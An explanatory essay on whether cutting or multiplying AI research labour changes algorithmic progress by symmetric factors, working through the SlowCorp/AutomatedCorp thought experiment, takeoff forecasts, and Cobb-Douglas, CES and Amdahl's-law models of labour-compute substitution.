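# Whether slowdown and speedup effects on research output are symmetric

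## The symmetry argument about slower and faster researchers

Research output is the rate at which a laboratory, a company or a whole field makes useful progress per unit of calendar time. It depends on how many researchers there are, how fast and how well they work, and what equipment they have. The symmetry question is whether increasing one of these inputs by some factor would multiply output by as much as decreasing it by the same factor would divide it. For example, if a laboratory whose staff worked ten times slower would get a fifth as much done, would one whose staff worked ten times faster get five times as much done? This question comes up mostly in forecasts of artificial intelligence. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, but nobody has yet observed a company in which they do all of it, so forecasters look for indirect ways to guess how fast such a company would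 move.

In AI research, the output at issue is mainly algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let developers reach a given capability with less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level. By one simple measure, the computation needed to train a model to predict text as well as OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A laboratory that sustained ten times the research output for a year would make ten years of progress at that rate, and its methods would become more than 10,000 times as efficient.

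Compute is the computing power available for experiments, training and running models. Forecasters often count it in H100s, which are Nvidia chips made for AI work; one H100 running for a year supplies one H100-year. On the labour side, serial speed is how fast each researcher thinks and works, and parallel labour is the number of researchers working at the same time. One cannot always replace the other. When each step of a project depends on the result of the previous step, a faster researcher finishes the project sooner, while a second researcher may only have to wait.

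### Why forecasters want a speedup factor

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI systems reach the level of expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

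It is harder to say how much faster such a workforce would move the field. Chan and colleagues argue that the speedup could be substantial because, in the reverse case, AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. They don't quantify "dramatically". They also list frictions that could limit the speedup, including diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and long training runs.

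Forecasters need the number to convert years of human work into dates. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is the number of weeks of progress without AI help that would equal one week with it, with training compute roughly fixed in both cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that humans alone would need about four years to get from an AI system that outdoes the best coders to one that outdoes the best AI researchers, unless the first system could already do both, to which they gave a 15 per cent chance. In their simulation, the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 along the way, which cuts the median time to 0.3 years. With a constant multiplier of 2, the same four years of work would take two years.

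Such forecasts remain imprecise. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland put the median time from an automated coder to superintelligence at two years, and the 80th percentile at ten years or a bit more. The AI evaluator METR has considered the consequences of faster progress. METR (2025) asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration, in which the progress that took a year between 2018 and 2024 would take four months. In a note from METR (2026), two of its researchers explained that they pursue this line of work because they want to forecast capabilities and need to know whether to expect an acceleration.

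Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes between how suddenly progress changes from human-driven to AI-driven, how much it initially speeds up as a result, and whether it keeps accelerating afterwards. The symmetry argument is relevant only to the initial speed-up.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a May 2025 post written mainly by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, with Eli Lifland, gives the fullest statement of the argument. It compares three imaginary companies. In philosophy, an "intuition pump" is a thought experiment that draws out a judgement people already hold. The first six rows of the table below follow the post, and the last two are calculated from them.

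| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands for | NormalCorp with slower, fewer and less able staff | A future leading AI company | A future company with fully automated AI research |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
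| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |
| Researcher-years of work | about 16 | 4,000 | 10 million |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

The time row shows how much working time each company's staff experience during the same calendar year. AutomatedCorp's researchers work 50 times faster than humans, so they get 50 years of work out of the year. SlowCorp's staff are about 50 times slower than normal, so they get a week's work. Each company actually owns 10 million chips for that year. The chip counts in the table differ because the same amount of computation is spread over a week, a year or 50 years of working time.

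NormalCorp has several times as much computing power as Google DeepMind had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimated that Google DeepMind then had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, with OpenAI perhaps slightly ahead. NormalCorp's staff of 4,000 consists of a core of around 300 experienced people, plus whoever the company could hire in a few years of aggressive recruiting at high salaries. It may employ a fifth of the thousand best people in the field, but most of its staff are closer to ordinary technology workers.

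AutomatedCorp's figures come from *AI 2027*, and Greenblatt reached similar ones independently. They describe a time somewhat after full automation first arrives, when AI researchers need less compute to run. The company can run each one at 50 times human speed on about ten H100s, so its 200,000 researchers use a fifth of its chips. Better methods have also reduced the compute that experiments need. Training a system about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might take 100 H100s one week. One H100 per researcher therefore allows much more experimentation than it would today.

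Greenblatt and Lifland initially guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in at most about a tenth of its year, or roughly five weeks. SlowCorp's slowdown factor, the number of times lower its research output is, would then be at least 10. They then argue that the move from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp resembles the move from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, except that it adds ten times more people and raises quality in a somewhat different way. So the speedup factor should be at least similar, "at least roughly 10x", and their best guess is around 20.

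These guesses are small compared with the changes in labour. NormalCorp puts in 250 times as many researcher-years as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp puts in 2,500 times as many as NormalCorp. Guesses of only 10 and 20 times already allow heavily for fixed compute and the difficulty of using very large teams. They also cover only algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of current AI progress comes from larger training runs, so a large speedup in software would raise the overall pace by about half as much.

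### From slowdown to speedup, and back

As premises and conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. With the same compute, NormalCorp would make at least ten times as much algorithmic progress as SlowCorp.
2. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies the researchers' speed, number and quality by at least as much as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.
3. Over this range, equal multiples of research labour bring roughly equal multiples of research output.
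4. Therefore AutomatedCorp would make at least about ten times as much algorithmic progress as NormalCorp.

Premise 1 is a judgement about a hypothetical company. It is still somewhat persuasive, because people who have worked in research know what it is like to be short of time and colleagues, while few of them know what it is like to have 50 years. Premise 2 mostly follows from how Greenblatt and Lifland built the example, though the quality step is open to argument. Premise 3 is the symmetry claim, and the inference depends on it. Economists would put it as a claim about the production function, the formula that relates a company's output to its inputs. Greenblatt and Lifland defend it by asking why today's laboratories would happen to be at the one point where adding labour stops mattering and removing it still hurts. They illustrate the question with a story about slow aliens who face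 the same puzzle.

The same premises work in reverse. Suppose compute limits AI research so tightly that AutomatedCorp would advance only twice as fast as NormalCorp. If premises 2 and 3 hold, the smaller step down to SlowCorp should at most halve progress. So 800 middling researchers with one week to work and an enormous stock of chips would achieve at least half of what 4,000 better ones achieve in six months. Some people may accept that. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that anyone who expects SlowCorp to make similar progress to NormalCorp should, by the same reasoning, expect limited acceleration from automation. The argument therefore rules out believing both that slower researchers would cripple a laboratory and that much faster ones would barely help it, unless there is a reason for the asymmetry. It does not by itself establish that automation would bring a fast speedup.

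The inference gives only a rough lower bound. The premises support "at least 10", and going from there to 20 depends on Greenblatt's judgement about the extra staff. One reader, commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, found the model mostly right but still thought 10 more likely than 20, because large projects are hard to divide and manage. The difference matters because, according to the piece, it is somewhat hard to see how a multiplier above 20 could fail to yield at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within one year.

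### Why symmetry means equal ratios

If NormalCorp produces 100 units a year, SlowCorp produces 10 with a slowdown factor of 10, and AutomatedCorp produces 1,000 with a speedup factor of 10. In absolute terms, the slowdown loses 90 units and the speedup gains 900. But absolute amounts are a strange test of symmetry, because NormalCorp can lose at most 100 units, while its possible gain has no such limit. Under that test, every large speedup would be asymmetric by definition.

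Ratios avoid this. The steps from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are both tenfold, and they stay tenfold whatever unit of progress the forecaster picks, which is useful because the field has no agreed unit. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the three companies are equally spaced. Cunningham and colleagues use the same convention when they define an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the others stay fixed. It is the slope of output against that input on logarithmic axes. If the slope is the same everywhere, multiplying and dividing the input by the same number change the output by the same factor in opposite directions.

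Percentages can mislead here, because a laboratory that slows by 50 per cent halves its output, and the symmetrical counterpart is a doubling, not a gain of 50 per cent. A slowdown is also a speedup when viewed from the slower company, so compared with SlowCorp, NormalCorp has a greatly sped-up workforce. The symmetry argument is an extrapolation from one step up the scale of researcher speed to the next.

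Informal polls in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast illustrate how symmetry could fail, though for compute rather than labour. Six AI safety researchers gave a median speedup of 1.18 for ten times as much compute. With a tenth of their compute, they expected to work at 0.6 of their current pace, a slowdown factor of about 1.7. They therefore expected the loss of compute to slow them noticeably more than the gain would speed them up. A Twitter poll with 185 responses gave a higher median speedup for ten times the compute, towards the top of the range from 1.2 to 2. For leading AI companies, whose work depends more on compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland speculated that a tenth of the compute would reduce the pace to 0.4 of its current level, a slowdown factor of 2.5. These polls can't settle whether the effects are symmetric, because one had only six respondents and the other surveyed a different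 group.

### Speed, number and quality

Each step combines three changes, and only the change in speed is the same size in both, a factor of 50. That factor includes more than raw thinking speed. About a factor of three comes from AI systems working around the clock, and some of the rest comes from better coordination and from handing parts of a task to weaker, faster models. Headcount falls fivefold in the slowdown and rises fiftyfold in the speedup. The increase is deliberately larger to compensate for teams becoming less efficient as they grow.

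Quality is the hardest change to match. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, but its median researcher is as good as before. AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of the best human researchers, but no higher. A stricter design would have shifted the whole staff down and then up by the same amount, which would have given AutomatedCorp some researchers far better than any human. Greenblatt and Lifland avoided this because they thought readers would find abilities within the human range easier to judge, and because they expect early automated research to look more like many top-level researchers than a few superhuman ones. They also assume away a drawback of copying, which is that 200,000 similar minds might miss ideas that a more varied group would find.

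How much each change contributes is uncertain, but Kokotajlo and Lifland had tried to separate them a month earlier for a similar company, with AI researchers 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the human staff. Researchers who work 30 times faster have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. Extrapolation from the polls suggested that this would cut their pace to about 22 per cent of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speedup of about 7 (30 × 0.22). Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6, and by 2.5 for bringing everyone up to the level of the best. The product is a little over 50, which they reduced to 26 to allow for lost diversity.

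The factor for quality rests on a small symmetry assumption. Eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go at a company where everyone was as good as its best employee than at one where everyone was as good as its median employee. The median answer was 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a real company, with its mixture of talent, lies halfway between the two in ratio terms, a factor of 2.5 from each. Replacing all staff with median people would then slow research by the same factor that replacing them all with the best would speed it up. The survey did not measure where the real company lies. If a handful of excellent people already supply most of the good ideas, the company would lie nearer the top, and SlowCorp's loss would exceed AutomatedCorp's gain.

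### Leaving the speed of the machines out of it

The table is misleading in a way that Greenblatt and Lifland warn about. A company with 50 years to work could spend five of them on one training run with 50,000 H100s. AutomatedCorp's researchers only experience 50 years, and five of those years last a tenth of a calendar year. To finish the run in that time, they would have to spread it over 2.5 million chips, and some computations can't be divided that way. The thought experiment is meant to vary only the researchers, so the comparison should ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from long-running computations, as well as the trouble SlowCorp would have in making 500 million chips do anything useful within a week.

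Not every reader could follow the instruction, and one commenter under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* proposed a second version of SlowCorp that does not need it. This SlowCorp has 200,000 H100s for 50 years, just like AutomatedCorp, but its 800 employees come in for only one four-hour session a year. Each works 200 hours in total, a little more than a week around the clock. This SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp differ only in the human effort that goes into them. The commenter expected this SlowCorp to get a lot more done than the original, though still a lot less than AutomatedCorp.

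The change directly affects premise 1. If the slowdown feels tenfold partly because people picture half a billion chips being used in one week, then slow researchers alone account for a factor smaller than 10, and the speedup inferred from it is smaller too. One reply in the discussion was to hold the machines constant in another way, by giving SlowCorp 10 million chips that each run 50 times faster and AutomatedCorp chips that each run 50 times slower. The commenter answered that SlowCorp would then also need networks and parts deliveries that were 50 times faster, and limits on collecting web data that were 50 times higher. The response was that such things matter little to AI progress over about a year. The commenter agreed that they should be ignored, but could not stop having the intuition.

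Greenblatt and Lifland concede that there may be other asymmetries. The penalty for parallel work may grow with team size, and a few excellent researchers may matter more than a high median. A company that has balanced its spending between staff and compute may lose more from a shortage of labour than it would gain from a glut. They add that a week is an awkward length of time for humans, who lose much of it to starting up and switching tasks. They also say that someone with a detailed understanding of AI research might know that extra labour is already close to useless, and that at some extreme, better researchers must run out of improvements to make.

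## The mathematical condition for equal slowdowns and speedups

Whether the symmetry claim holds depends on the elasticity of research output (Y) with respect to labour (L), s = d(ln Y)/d(ln L). At an elasticity of 0.5, one per cent more labour raises output by about half a per cent.

A fiftyfold increase amounts to about 393 successive increases of one per cent, and the elasticity may drift along the way. The total effect depends on its average over the whole stretch, taken on a logarithmic scale. For a change by a factor of k:

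speedup factor = k^(average elasticity between L and kL)

slowdown factor = k^(average elasticity between L/k and L)

The slowdown and speedup factors are equal when the average elasticity over the decrease in labour equals the average over the increase. If the elasticity falls as labour grows, the slowdown is larger than the speedup, and if it rises, the speedup is larger. The two factors are equal for changes of every size and from every starting point only if the elasticity is constant.

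L is effective labour, a single number that combines the researchers' speed, number and quality. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* in effect assumes that effective labour at its imaginary companies grows with headcount to the power of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people, but only to the power of 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. A fivefold cut in staff from 4,000 then divides effective labour by 5^0.7, or about 3.1, and a fiftyfold increase multiplies it by 50^0.3, or about 3.2. The calculations below skip this step and multiply or divide L itself by 50.

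### Cobb-Douglas, where the elasticity is constant

The simplest formula with a constant elasticity is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which takes its name from Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas:

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

K is the other input, which in AI research is the compute available for experiments. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of output with respect to compute, and 1 − α is the elasticity with respect to labour. Multiplying L by any factor k multiplies output by k^(1−α), and dividing L by k divides output by the same factor, so the two effects are exactly symmetric. With α = 0.5, a fiftyfold change in labour changes output by a factor of √50, or about 7.1, in either direction.

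This symmetry is compatible with diminishing returns, where each additional researcher contributes less than the one before. With α = 0.5, a laboratory has to quadruple its labour to double its output, and quadruple it again to double its output again. Each quadrupling has the same proportional effect, so undoing one halves the output. Doubting that a much larger workforce would increase output in proportion to its size is therefore not by itself a reason to expect asymmetry.

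### CES, where the elasticity can change

The CES production function, for "constant elasticity of substitution", allows for other cases. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces its introduction into economics to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. By the time of Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, it was already "now famous". With two inputs, it reads:

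Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y, K and L are again output, compute and labour, each measured as a multiple of its present amount, so all three equal 1 today. The weight α is then compute's elasticity today, and 1 − α is labour's. The new symbol, ρ, is the substitution parameter, which describes how well one input can replace the other. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. It measures how easily a laboratory can substitute between labour and compute. Unlike labour's elasticity, which generally varies, σ is constant in this formula.

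Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula to AI research, with Y as the pace of software progress and α set to 0.5. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same function written with σ, and its estimates of σ for AI companies are both above and below 1.

Cobb-Douglas is the case ρ = 0, which has to be taken as a limit because the exponent 1/ρ is undefined there. When ρ is close to 0, L^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ ln L and K^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ ln K, so the bracket is approximately 1 + ρ[α ln K + (1 − α) ln L]. Raising this to the power 1/ρ gives, in the limit, K^α L^(1−α).

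For any other ρ, labour's elasticity depends on how much labour there is:

s = (1 − α)L^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as L grows, so the elasticity falls. With α = 0.5, K = 1 and ρ = −0.4, the elasticity is 0.83 at a fiftieth of today's labour, 0.5 at today's level and 0.17 at fifty times that level. Economists call such inputs complements. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of wheat, which needs both land and water. A farmer with a hundredth of the water would harvest far less, but a hundred times as much water would add little. When ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes and the elasticity rises with L, because labour can do work that compute used to do.

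The sign of ρ therefore determines which effect is larger. The slowdown is larger when the inputs are complements, the speedup is larger when they are substitutes, and the two are equal at ρ = 0. The next table shows the effects of a fiftyfold change in labour with α = 0.5 and K = 1.

| ρ | σ | Slowdown factor, labour ÷ 50 | Speedup factor, labour × 50 | Ceiling on the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
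| −1 | 0.50 | 25.5 | 1.96 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 14.2 | 3.5 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 7.1 | 7.1 | none |
| +0.2 | 1.25 | 4.9 | 10.3 | none |

The ceiling is the speedup that a laboratory would approach if its labour grew without limit while its compute stayed the same. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving Y = α^(1/ρ), which is 32 when ρ = −0.2. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the general principle "weak links". If tasks are complements, infinite output of some of them, or even nearly all, still leaves total output finite. If they are substitutes, as at ρ = +0.2, the speedup has no ceiling, but the slowdown can never exceed a factor of 32 because compute alone would keep some research going.

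Slowdowns and speedups can be unequal even when the ceiling is high. At ρ = −0.1 the ceiling is 1,024, but a fiftyfold change gives a slowdown of 8.6 and a speedup of 5.8. Forethought considers the range from −0.2 to 0 the most likely for AI research, and judges that the exact value makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for deciding whether progress would accelerate at all, but it understates how much the value affects the size of the speedup. With 1,000 times the labour, the formula gives a speedup of 32 at ρ = 0 and about 10 at ρ = −0.2.

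### What a gain in compute implies about a loss of labour

In every row of the table, the slowdown and the speedup multiply to 50. This follows from constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. A company with a fiftieth of the labour and unchanged compute has the same ratio of inputs as a company with normal labour and 50 times the compute, but a fiftieth of each input, so it produces a fiftieth of the output. The slowdown from losing labour therefore equals 50 divided by the speedup from gaining compute. When α is 0.5, compute and labour are interchangeable in the formula, so the slowdown also equals 50 divided by the speedup from gaining labour.

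Constant returns are a fair assumption for changes in speed. If the staff and the chips all worked ten times faster, the company would get ten times as much done in a calendar year. The assumption is weaker for headcount, because larger teams lose some of their effort to coordination.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for labour from the small poll about compute in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. The six AI safety researchers expected ten times the compute to speed up their work by a factor of 1.18, which implies that staff working ten times slower would reduce output by a factor of 10/1.18, or about 8.5. With a tenth of the compute, they expected to work at 0.6 of their current pace, which implies that staff working ten times faster would raise output by a factor of 10 × 0.6, or 6. These answers weakly suggest that compute and labour are mild complements.

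A constant parallelisation penalty, the loss from adding researchers instead of speeding up those already there, would not create an asymmetry by itself. Whitfill and Wu allow for such a penalty by raising the whole CES expression to a power λ, which is at most 1. With λ = 0.5, the Cobb-Douglas slowdown and speedup both shrink from 7.1 to 2.7. At ρ = −0.2, the slowdown shrinks from 10.3 to 3.2 and the speedup from 4.9 to 2.2, so the slowdown is still larger. A penalty that grew with the size of the workforce would create an asymmetry, because it would lower the elasticity as the workforce grew.

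### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers worked out one severe form of this asymmetry in the 1960s. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, was arguing against the idea that the future lay in connecting many processors. He observed that about 40 per cent of the instructions in production runs were for data-management "housekeeping", which appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it (Amdahl, 1967). A special-purpose machine might halve this overhead, but was very unlikely to reduce it to a third. Amdahl concluded that overhead alone would limit throughput to between five and seven times the sequential rate. Those limits correspond to sequential shares of 20 and 14 per cent.

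The 1967 paper has no equations, but its argument has become a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the time spent on a job speeds up by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If a fraction p of a job speeds up by a factor of k, a job that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − p + p/k, so the speedup factor is 1/(1 − p + p/k). If the same fraction instead slows down by a factor of k, the job takes 1 − p + pk, which is also the slowdown factor. For example, suppose a research project takes 100 days, half spent on human work and half on waiting for experiments. If the researchers were 50 times slower, the human work would take 2,500 days and the project 2,550, a slowdown factor of 25.5. If they were 50 times faster, the human work would take one day and the project 51, a speedup factor of 1.96.

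Amdahl's law is the CES function with ρ = −1. When K = 1, the function becomes Y = 1/[α + (1 − α)/L], which is Amdahl's formula with 1 − α as the fraction p and L as the factor k. The exponent is −1 because the durations of the steps add up, and each step's duration is one divided by its speed. Cunningham and colleagues use the same structure for two algorithms that a company needs together. If the total compute is the sum of what each algorithm uses, overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. As A₂ improves while A₁ stays fixed, the elasticity of A with respect to A₂ falls towards zero.

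Amdahl's law applies to research only to the extent that the steps and the work in each stay fixed. In a note printed with the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that enlarging the problem makes the sequential component negligible, so large numbers of processors become very efficient. Amdahl also conceded that engineers had got past successive bottlenecks in sequential computers, even though it was hard to foresee how. Researchers with plenty of time and few chips could similarly choose projects with less waiting, or think longer before each experiment. The more they can rearrange their work, the closer ρ gets to zero. If they cannot rearrange any of it, ρ = −1 is the right value for a sequence of steps.

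The asymmetry can be even more extreme than under Amdahl's law. As ρ becomes more negative, the inputs come closer to being needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. In the limit, a company with exactly enough of both inputs would produce a fiftieth as much with a fiftieth of its labour, but would produce no more with 50 times its labour.

### Why small changes look symmetric

The CES formula also gives an exact expression for the imbalance between the two effects. If s is labour's elasticity today:

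slowdown ÷ speedup = [1 + s(1 − s)(k^(ρ/2) − k^(−ρ/2))²]^(−1/ρ)

For any nonzero ρ, the bracket is greater than 1 because s is between 0 and 1 and the last term is a square. A negative ρ makes the exponent positive, so the slowdown is larger than the speedup. A positive ρ makes the exponent negative, so the speedup is larger. The rule about complements and substitutes therefore holds for every size of change and every value of α, not just those in the table.

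When ρ ln k is fairly small, a simpler expression comes close:

slowdown ÷ speedup ≈ exp[−ρ s(1 − s)(ln k)²]

The logarithm of the imbalance grows with the square of the logarithm of the change. The logarithm of 50 is about twice that of 7, so the logarithm of the imbalance is about four times as large for a fiftyfold change as for a sevenfold one. The factor s(1 − s) is greatest when s = 0.5 and is close to zero when one input accounts for nearly all of the output.

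The imbalance almost disappears for small changes, whatever the value of ρ. With ρ = −0.4 and s = 0.5, doubling labour raises output by a factor of 1.38 and halving it reduces output by a factor of 1.45, a difference of 5 per cent. The factors are 2.4 and 4.1 for a tenfold change, and 3.5 and 14.2 for a fiftyfold change, where the slowdown is four times as large as the speedup. The simpler expression gives 4.6 for the fiftyfold ratio. It is more accurate at ρ = −0.2, where it gives 2.15 and the exact ratio is 2.11, and poor at ρ = −1, where it gives 46 and the exact ratio is 13.

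Everyday experience is therefore a weak guide to whether slowdowns and speedups are symmetric. A laboratory manager who has seen teams grow by half and shrink by a third may truthfully report that the gains and losses matched. Over that range, complements would produce almost the same results as Cobb-Douglas, and ordinary variation in research output would hide the difference. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ also often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the CES function over the range that automated research would require.

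### One slowdown and three possible speedups

Suppose three forecasters agree that a laboratory with a fiftieth of its present labour and the same compute would produce a tenth as much research. Each then estimates how much it would produce with 50 times its present labour.

The first uses Cobb-Douglas. The exponent on labour must satisfy 50^(1−α) = 10, so 1 − α = ln 10/ln 50, or about 0.59. The speedup is 50^0.59, which is also 10.

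The second case uses the CES function with ρ = −0.2 and equal weights. The slowdown is 10.3, close enough to the agreed figure of 10, and the speedup is 4.9. Adjusting the weights to make the slowdown exactly 10 would lower the speedup to 4.7.

The third uses Amdahl's law, where p is the share of time that researchers' own work takes up at present. If making that work 50 times slower slows output by a factor of 10, then 1 − p + 50p = 10, so p is 9/49, or about 0.18. Making the same work 50 times faster gives a speedup of only 1/(0.82 + 0.004), or about 1.2, and even infinitely fast researchers would barely increase that.

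| | Cobb-Douglas | CES, ρ = −0.2 | Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's elasticity today | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Slowdown factor, labour ÷ 50 | 10 | 10.3 | 10 |
| Speedup factor, labour × 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Speedup factor, labour × 50 | 10 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Ceiling on the speedup | none | 32 | 1.2 |

The slowdown alone therefore does not determine the speedup. A tenfold slowdown is compatible with almost no speedup, a tenfold speedup, or a larger one. If labour and compute were mild substitutes, with ρ = +0.2, the speedup would be about 19-fold. A judgement about a company of very slow researchers gives the average elasticity below the present level of labour, but forecasting a speedup requires the average above it.

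In the third forecaster's case, researchers account for only 18 per cent of the time at first, but slowing them down fiftyfold raises their share to about 92 per cent and slows the whole laboratory tenfold. Nearly all of that slowdown comes after researchers have become the bottleneck, which is the situation people picture when they imagine the slow company. They can be right that the company would get very little done, but their intuition is almost no evidence about a laboratory where researchers are not the bottleneck.

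Knowing labour's elasticity today would narrow the range of possible speedups a good deal. Within the CES family, that elasticity and the size of a slowdown together determine ρ, and therefore the speedup. In a competitive market, the elasticity equals labour's share of spending, for which Jones and Tonetti derive a formula of the same shape as the one for s above. A laboratory could also estimate the elasticity directly by changing its effective labour by a moderate amount. Doubling effective labour would raise output by about 50 per cent under Cobb-Douglas, 40 per cent with ρ = −0.2 and 10 per cent under Amdahl's law. The 10 per cent increase would be fairly easy to tell from the other two. Increases of 50 and 40 per cent would be much harder to tell apart, although the corresponding speedups, 10 and 4.9, differ by a factor of two.

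## Whether labour can stand in for compute in AI research

To infer a speedup from a slowdown, forecasters need a rough estimate of ρ, the substitution parameter. Researchers usually find out whether a new training method works by training models with it, which takes compute. If an AI company suddenly had 50 times the labour and the same chips, its staff could think of far more experiments than they could run. But they could also save compute by choosing experiments more carefully, running smaller ones and stopping unpromising ones early. The more compute they saved, the closer ρ would be to zero, and the closer the slowdown and the speedup would be to equal.

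### An objection borrowed from manufacturing

In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI warned that experiments probably drive much of the progress in AI efficiency, and that better software might not greatly reduce the compute those experiments need. In a later post, which Forethought quotes, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of how far experiments and insight complement each other in AI research, so it used one from the wider economy. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that complementarity of this strength would stop a software-only acceleration before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

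Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, could not trace that last figure, so he reconstructed the argument from the CES formula. With equal weights on labour and compute and a ρ of −0.4, the maximum pace is about six times today's, and even that would fall as ideas became harder to find.

The objection rests on more than one study. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of AI and labour markets in developing countries, cites a 2021 version of Oberfield and Raval's work with elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 0.7, which would put the ceiling between 2 and about 5. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. But the 2026 paper also points out that Oberfield and Raval studied traditional capital. An AI laboratory's chips mostly help its researchers find things out, rather than making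 products as a factory's machines do.

### Davidson's replies

Some of Davidson's replies only weaken the evidence from manufacturing. ρ is hard to estimate, and extrapolating from the estimates is risky because they cover a narrow range of inputs. Both points are sound, but they make ρ more uncertain without making it higher. Estimates over longer periods do tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise around the inputs they have plenty of.

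Another reply is that manufacturing studies measure the effect of more workers, whereas automated research would also bring cleverer and faster ones. Davidson expects compute to limit the gains from better workers less than the gains from extra workers. But effective labour already includes quality, and the ceiling holds for any amount of effective labour. Quality raises the ceiling only if better researchers learn more from each hour of chip time, for instance by picking experiments that are more likely to be informative. If better choices doubled what a laboratory learned from its compute, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would rise from about 6 to about 11. Good judgement probably does raise the ceiling to some extent. The same effect would make the slowdown larger, because poor researchers waste chip time.

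Davidson also argues that compute is not really the fixed input, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Labour and effective compute therefore both grow during a software acceleration. This is a good argument about what happens after the acceleration begins, but a weaker one about the initial speedup. The algorithms are no better when the extra researchers first arrive, so the old ceiling on research speed still applies. It might not apply for long. If algorithmic efficiency normally rises 2.5-fold a year, research at six times the normal pace would double it in under seven weeks, provided that ideas did not become harder to find.

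Davidson thinks the ceilings are too low. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined the field today, with no new chips, Davidson finds it implausible that software would improve less than 10 times as fast, and somewhat implausible that it would improve less than 30 times as fast. With equal weights, ceilings of 10 and 30 correspond to a ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2. Davidson reached this view by thinking through what a laboratory could do with abundant labour and discussing it with AI researchers. The laboratory could optimise every part of its software, generate much better ideas, and get more out of small experiments. A washing-machine factory has fewer such options, so manufacturing data may overstate the bottleneck.

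Davidson's preferred range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0, follows directly from this reply. Davidson starts from a judgement that the speedup could be large and works back to ρ, so a forecaster who puts that ρ into the CES formula recovers the same judgement. The range is therefore limited evidence on whether slowdown and speedup effects are symmetric.

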